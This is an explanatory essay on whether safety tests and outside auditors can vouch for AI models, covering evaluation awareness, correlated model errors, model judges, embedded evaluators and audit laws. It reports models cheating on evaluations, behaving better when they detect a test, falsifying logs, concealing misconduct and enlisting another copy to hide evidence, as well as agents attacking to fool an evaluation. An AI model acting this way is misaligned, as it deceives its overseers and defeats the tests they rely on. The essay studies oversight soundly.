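The evidence about the agents' motive comes largely from what they wrote, which may not reflect their actual reasoning. In this case their activity supports what they wrote, since most of the work on the board before the attack concerned ways to fool the evaluation. The agents also recognised that the attack was out of bounds and unethical, so explaining the rules better might not have stopped them. The investigators did not examine earlier incidents in training, so their report can't show how this behaviour developed.

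### The case for believing the tests

The agents at Hugging Face behaved badly during a test, whereas the inspector has to fear a model that behaves well under test and badly in use. Tests often reveal faults. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that, in internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always accurately report what it had done. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that it had become better at completing complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits that users set.

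According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra had stayed within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol in earlier tests. A new version can therefore do better or worse than the last on the company's tests, which could not happen if every new model simply recognised the tests and behaved well. The tests may still miss faults that appear only when a model does not detect that it is being tested.

Awareness may also leave behaviour unchanged. In many of OpenAI's tests, o3's rate of misconduct stayed about the same or rose while the model reasoned increasingly about oversight. In one test, o3 filled in a private survey about its wish for power and then had to give a safety board a copy. Its rate of misconduct ended close to where it had started, although it reasoned more and more about who might be checking.

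On 3 November 2026, the OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen published a study comparing how well six models respected warnings in a test and in similar real situations, taken from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that the models voiced awareness of being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones. Yet all six did worse at respecting warnings in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

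The models' interpretation of the test's purpose seems to explain much of this. They succeeded in 61.3% of the attempts in which they correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, but in only 22.8% of those in which they mistook it for a test of resisting malicious instructions, presumably because they treated the warning as a trick. Knowing how often a model recognises a test is therefore not enough to predict even whether the test will overstate or understate how well the model behaves in use. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match test cases with real ones only approximately, and that six models are a small sample.

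GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly, and OpenAI noticed and reported it. METR finds this somewhat reassuring because it suggests that OpenAI would also detect worse tendencies, such as systematic attempts to gain power. METR says it might worry more if future models showed far fewer faults, because those models might have learned to avoid detection.

Goldman's likelihood ratio explains why an absence of observed faults can be alarming, since a model that hides its faults may be as likely to produce a clean record as one that has improved. It is less clear that finding faults should be reassuring, because catching open misconduct is only weak evidence that OpenAI would catch hidden misconduct. The incidents OpenAI reported included attempts by the model to have another copy conceal evidence.

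### Telling improvement from recognition

The testing company Gray Swan recently measured how often models exploit gaps in scoring instead of doing the task. The rates were 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. The models with low rates may cheat less everywhere, or only where they recognise a test, and these results don't show which.

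The most direct way to check whether a model behaves differently under test is to change only the signs that it is being tested. In November 2026, the pseudonymous researcher peralice added one line to a task designed to tempt models into cheating, telling the model that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour (peralice 2026, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*). Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, barely changed, from 57% to 53%. This is good evidence that the line affected Fable 5.2's behaviour, but it comes from one task and a few days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative. Fable 5.2 also exploited flaws in an ordinary programming task that was not designed as a trap, so its low scores on obvious traps may make it look better behaved than it is.

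Researchers can make the same comparison inside a model by suppressing the internal patterns that go with recognising a test. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which such changes affected safety-relevant behaviour. This method could reveal an effect even if the model never mentions the test. Researchers would also have to make random changes of the same size as a control, because any interference might make a model behave worse.

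Either experiment could help explain a result that OpenAI has been unable to account for. In a test that tempted o3 to falsify a log, the version from late in capability training falsified it 95.2% of the time and reasoned about grading or oversight in 54.9% of attempts. In the released version, those figures were 0.7% and 2.7%. Safety training may have taught the model to behave well for the right reasons, or only to stop writing about the grader. If the falsification returned when researchers removed every sign of oversight, the second explanation would be more likely.

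Records of real use provide a further check. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the company's monitoring of internal use caught attempts to get round restrictions, or more rarely to gain illegitimate access to a service, in fewer than 0.01% of the model's outputs. These attempts were aimed at finishing the user's task. Such records are better evidence about ordinary use than a test, but they include only what the monitors detected. The figure can't be compared directly with a cheating rate of 4.1%, because cheating would rarely help with an ordinary request.

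Experiments are easiest when the fault is common. If a model misbehaved in 5% of runs without signs of a test and 1% of runs with them, about 300 runs of each kind would probably be enough to detect the difference. At rates of 0.05% and 0.01%, researchers would need about 30,000 of each.

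## Whether outside experts can vouch for a model

Most patients judge a doctor by his licence and by other doctors' referrals, without checking his past diagnoses or following his arguments. In the United States, a state board licenses doctors who have a medical degree, have passed national examinations and have trained under supervision, and it can take the licence away from one who proves dangerous. Like other credentials, a licence is evidence that a doctor is generally competent, not that he has read a particular heart trace correctly.

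Rolin's *Trust in Science* explains why it can be reasonable to rely on outside experts. Evidence about a scientist's honesty and skill can support trust in her, and so can evidence about her scientific community. If her colleagues are likely to discover and punish fraud, she has a reason to be careful whatever her character. Rolin also expects a community to respond to criticism after publication and to hear all its members, because a consensus that ignores some of their work may be spurious. People who can rely on these practices don't have to investigate every scientist from scratch.

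Rolin discusses Stephen Turner's idea that certificates are like goods in a market. Universities, journals and funding agencies supply the certificates, and a supplier gains credibility if its certificates prove reliable. The market works badly if one supplier dominates it or new ones cannot enter.

These practices still miss a lot of fraud, as Hardwig warned, and the patient has to decide which examiners to believe. Rolin answers that people may sometimes assume a source is trustworthy until they have a reason to doubt it. That seems sensible for medical boards, whose failures have had generations to come to light. The assumption is harder to defend for evaluators of AI models, because most of their organisations are only a few years old.

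### Agreement among models

A patient may describe her symptoms to three chatbots and get the same diagnosis from each. By Goldman's likelihood ratio, the second and third answers add little evidence if the chatbots tend to make the same mistakes, even though she may feel that she has three opinions.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often language models give the same wrong answer. They used the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard, and those of 71 models to 14,042 questions from another. On the first leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, averaged over all pairs, compared with 13% if they had chosen at random among the wrong answers. On the second, the figures were 60% and 33%.

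Models were more likely to agree on wrong answers if they came from the same company or had the same basic architecture. But a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. More accurate models also shared more of their wrong answers, even after the researchers accounted for company and architecture.

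Some of this agreement may be harmless. If the answer key is wrong, two good models will be marked wrong for giving the same correct answer, which could explain part of the extra agreement among accurate models. One wrong option may also be more plausible than the others, so that both people and models tend to choose it. But a patient most needs an independent opinion when the wrong answer is plausible.

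Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. The odds that the first model's answer is right are 4 to 1. If the second model agrees, we multiply those odds by Goldman's ratio, which here is the rate at which the second model agrees with the first model's right answers divided by the rate at which it agrees with the first model's wrong answers.

If the two models' mistakes are independent, the second model agrees with 80% of the first's right answers but only about 7% of its wrong ones, because it must make a mistake (20%) and then choose the same one of three wrong options. Now suppose the second model also fails on 60% of the questions the first gets wrong (an invented figure) and gives the same wrong answer to 60% of those, as on Kim and colleagues' second leaderboard. It then agrees with 36% of the first model's wrong answers. It also agrees with 90% of the right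 ones, since it is still right 80% of the time overall.

| How the mistakes are related | Second agrees if first is right | Second agrees if first is wrong | Ratio | Chance that a shared answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.8 | 0.07 | 12 | 98% |
| Partly shared | 0.9 | 0.36 | 2.5 | 91% |
| Identical | 1 | 1 | 1 | 80% |

With partly shared mistakes, about one shared answer in 11 is wrong, compared with one in 49 if the mistakes are independent.

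Asking more models may not solve the problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. Those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%, and at least one model was right on 98.4%. If 15 models made independent mistakes and each was right only 70% of the time, the majority would be right about 95% of the time. A user who does not know which model is best may still have reason to follow the majority, but she should not treat the 15 votes as independent.

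Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market with 20 firms. Each firm used a randomly chosen model to rank the applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants received no interviews, compared with about 0.3% if the rankings had been random. Firms filling the same kind of job should agree to some extent about who is unqualified. But if one model wrongly ranks an applicant low, the next is more likely to make the same mistake.

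### Models that judge other models

Developers also use models as examiners, because people cannot grade all the answers that models produce. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether these judges favour models that resemble them. Two accurate models will often agree simply because both are right, so the researchers used a measure that allows for accuracy:

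similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is how much two independent models with the same accuracy would agree, so a score of 0 means that two models agree no more than that.

Nine models judged written answers by 39 models to 8,707 questions, without an answer key. The 39 models had also answered the questions in multiple-choice form, which measured their accuracy. Judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, and the average correlation between similarity and score was 0.84. Some of those models deserved their scores, but after the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from a smaller Qwen model correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version, the smaller Qwen model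 was right 41% of the time and Llama 51%.

Shared mistakes can produce this kind of bias. Suppose a judge answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly and passes any answer that matches its own. A weaker model gets 600 right, including 580 of the judge's 800. Both are wrong on 180 questions, and if they give the same wrong answer to 60% of those, the judge passes 580 + 108 = 688 answers. The weaker model therefore scores nearly 69%, although its true accuracy is 60%. Kim and colleagues found this pattern in their data. They also found that judges underrated models that were better than they were, because a judge rejects right answers to questions it gets wrong.

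Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that mistakes became more similar as models became more capable. They warn that this is a correlation and that they measured similarity only on multiple-choice questions. The models are now about two years old, so the exact figures may no longer hold, but the Colombian results from October 2026 suggest that shared mistakes are still common.

Human evaluators also rely on models. The investigators of the attack on Hugging Face had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. They reported that the agents had significantly worse judgement than human researchers, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

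### What an outside evaluator can examine

An examiner who watches a doctor at work can learn things that a written test would miss. Evaluators of models have had several levels of access:

| Access | What evaluators can examine | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Released model | Its answers to their own tests | How the company trained it and uses it internally |
| Final version before release | The same, early enough to delay the release | Problems that arose earlier in development |
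| Internal models and company information | Unreleased models, their written reasoning, and how the company monitors them | Anything the company does not provide |
| Work inside the company on agreed terms | Selected training records, past test results and approved staff | Other staff, internal messages and records outside the agreement |
| Access like an employee's | Code, training systems and colleagues | Whatever they lack the time or skill to find |

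METR has used the first three. It tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek without the company's involvement, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, companies provided their most capable internal models, with unedited reasoning, and information about how they monitored those models. Each company then approved which non-public information METR could disclose.

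Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing a model's final version is not enough. The model may do harm inside the company long before its release. The risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model. And the model may recognise that it is being tested. Apollo argues that such testing could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development.

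In September 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced the first agreements on 16 November, with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms vary:

- Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the claims they will test, including that training did not reward models for subverting their developers and that monitors would detect reasoning behind such behaviour.
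- METR will look for misconduct in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and can set its own priorities within that run.
- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's tests for deception and similar faults. It will have a handful of models, at least one of them for internal use only.
- Goodfire will study models' internal workings, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

This access is more than most outsiders have had, but less than Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the safety group Nightingale says that only two of the four evaluators seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. She values interviews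 because employees can point out what an evaluator has overlooked. OpenAI replies that this kind of assessment has no standards yet, and that evaluators can ask to speak to staff outside the approved list.

Even with access, outside experts may be unable to assess a model. METR had OpenAI's cooperation but could not measure GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities robustly, and the Hugging Face investigators could not show how the agents' behaviour had developed. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says it is very difficult to ensure that results "tell us much outside of the specific settings" of a test.

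### Who chooses and pays the evaluators

For now, developers mostly choose their own evaluators. METR and Transluce take no payment for their assessments, but they depend on the developers for access and computing. Anthropic will pay its first embedded evaluator, the consulting company Accenture, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, would rule out this arrangement, because under its proposed conditions evaluators could have no other significant business with the developer. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money.

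Rolin reports Kevin Elliott's view that financial ties matter most when findings are ambiguous, and when the funder has a strong incentive and an opportunity to influence them. Evaluations of AI models often meet all these conditions. For example, METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR counted cheating, and a company would have reasons to prefer one way of counting.

A developer can also influence what the public learns after an honest evaluation. Suppose that evaluators would find a serious fault 60% of the time if a model had one, and never report a fault that is not there. A clean report then has this likelihood ratio in favour of the model:

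1 ÷ 0.4 = 2.5

If the company can keep half of the findings out of the public report, a faulty model will get a clean report 70% of the time:

1 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 1.4

A reader who started with even odds should be 71% confident that the model has no such fault in the first case, but only 59% in the second.

Sources told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over the publication of outside evaluators' reports as late as 5 October 2026. In Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, Anthropic says this does not accurately describe all of its discussions. It says evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but it reserves the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI says it only removes confidential information.

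OpenAI's November agreements partly protect against misuse of that power. Apollo says that OpenAI cannot request a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable, and that Apollo can explain how redactions affected its conclusions. But Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive its full findings.

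Employees may also be reluctant to talk. OpenAI dismissed three people in October for what it called breaches of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputes this.

Rival developers can also assess one another, much as doctors do. In August 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each tested the other's public models. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models* reports that Anthropic found OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini aligned with human intentions at least as well as Anthropic's own models overall. A developer's praise for a competitor's models is more convincing than praise for its own, although both companies gain if the public comes to trust AI.

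### What is law and what is a promise

Few of these arrangements are legal requirements. The main measures differ in who chooses the evaluator and what happens if a company does not comply:

| Measure | Status | Who chooses the evaluator | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois Senate Bill 315 | Law, with audits from 1 January 2028 | The developer | Up to $3 million per violation |
| European Union's AI Act | Law, with powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since August 2026 | The European Commission | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
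| Embedded evaluators | Company pledges of September 2026 | The developer | None |
| White House accord | Voluntary agreement of 29 September 2026 | The developer | None |

Illinois is the first American state to require annual independent audits of the largest AI developers, those that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* reports that state officials will receive the full audit reports, while the public will see redacted summaries. Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* explains that the developers hire the auditors themselves.

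The auditors will check whether a company follows its own safety framework. The law specifies which subjects the framework must cover, such as how the company decides that a model poses a catastrophic risk, but the company sets its own risk thresholds. A developer could pass the audit by following a weak framework. The maximum penalty for one violation is also small, at 0.6% of annual revenue even for a company just above the law's revenue threshold.

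Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand documents from a developer and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts it appoints. This is closer to medical licensing, because the developer does not choose its examiner. The Commission can also request access to the model, including its source code, so an evaluation does not have to depend on a voluntary agreement.

In the White House accord, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia promised to monitor their systems and work with an independent auditor or evaluator. OpenAI said its November agreements supported that commitment. Governments can also act after something goes wrong. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

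### Whether an audit can do the work of a licence

Supporters of audits can argue that users don't need to understand a model to rely on its certification, just as patients don't need to understand medicine to rely on a doctor's licence. Schmidt and Blatt's proposal for independent certifiers rests on the same division of labour. Models are also easier to certify than doctors in one respect, because every unmodified copy of a model has the same parameters. Examiners can test one copy thoroughly and apply much of what they learn to the rest, whereas two doctors with the same licence may differ greatly in skill.

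An audit can be worth something even when the examined party pays for it. Doctors pay to take their licensing exams, and companies pay the accountants who audit their books. It matters more whether the examiner can report a failure without losing income or access. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) draws on auditing in other industries and proposes that developers state specific safety claims for evaluators to verify or refute. This would at least make clear what a certificate covers.

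Critics reply that an auditor needs an agreed standard as well as a claim to check. While Illinois lawmakers were considering the bill, the industry group TechNet objected that it would require private auditors to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certifications. CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* reports that the bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, answered that specialist firms and large accounting firms could already do the work. These firms may well be able to check whether a company followed its procedures, but it is harder to show that those procedures make a model safe. Kumari, in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, describes an Anthropic paper of November 2026 which argues that common single-prompt tests may not reveal how models behave in longer, real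 conversations.

Auditors also have to keep up with new models. METR published its assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, and OpenAI began releasing its successor in September. An annual audit could examine a company's procedures but miss a fault that appeared and did harm between inspections. Medical boards face a slower version of this problem, since doctors' skills change over years.

The greatest difference is that a medical board can stop a dangerous doctor from practising, while Transluce can report that OpenAI's tests are inadequate but cannot stop OpenAI from using a model. No one yet oversees evaluators the way medical boards oversee doctors. As a modest start, California's Assembly Bill 1405 would create a public register where AI auditors would enrol and people could report misconduct by auditors.

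The case for certification is much stronger for the heart model than for a general-purpose language model. Cardiologists largely agree on what premature ventricular contractions look like, and examiners could collect traces from hospitals that the maker did not choose. They could report errors separately for children and people with pacemakers, and a regulator could require a new test after each change to the model. The patient could then rely on the certificate much as she relies on her doctor's licence. Evaluators of language models have no comparable answer key for honesty or restraint. They can often prove that a model has a particular fault, but finding no faults is much weaker evidence that none exist, especially if the developer decided what they could examine.
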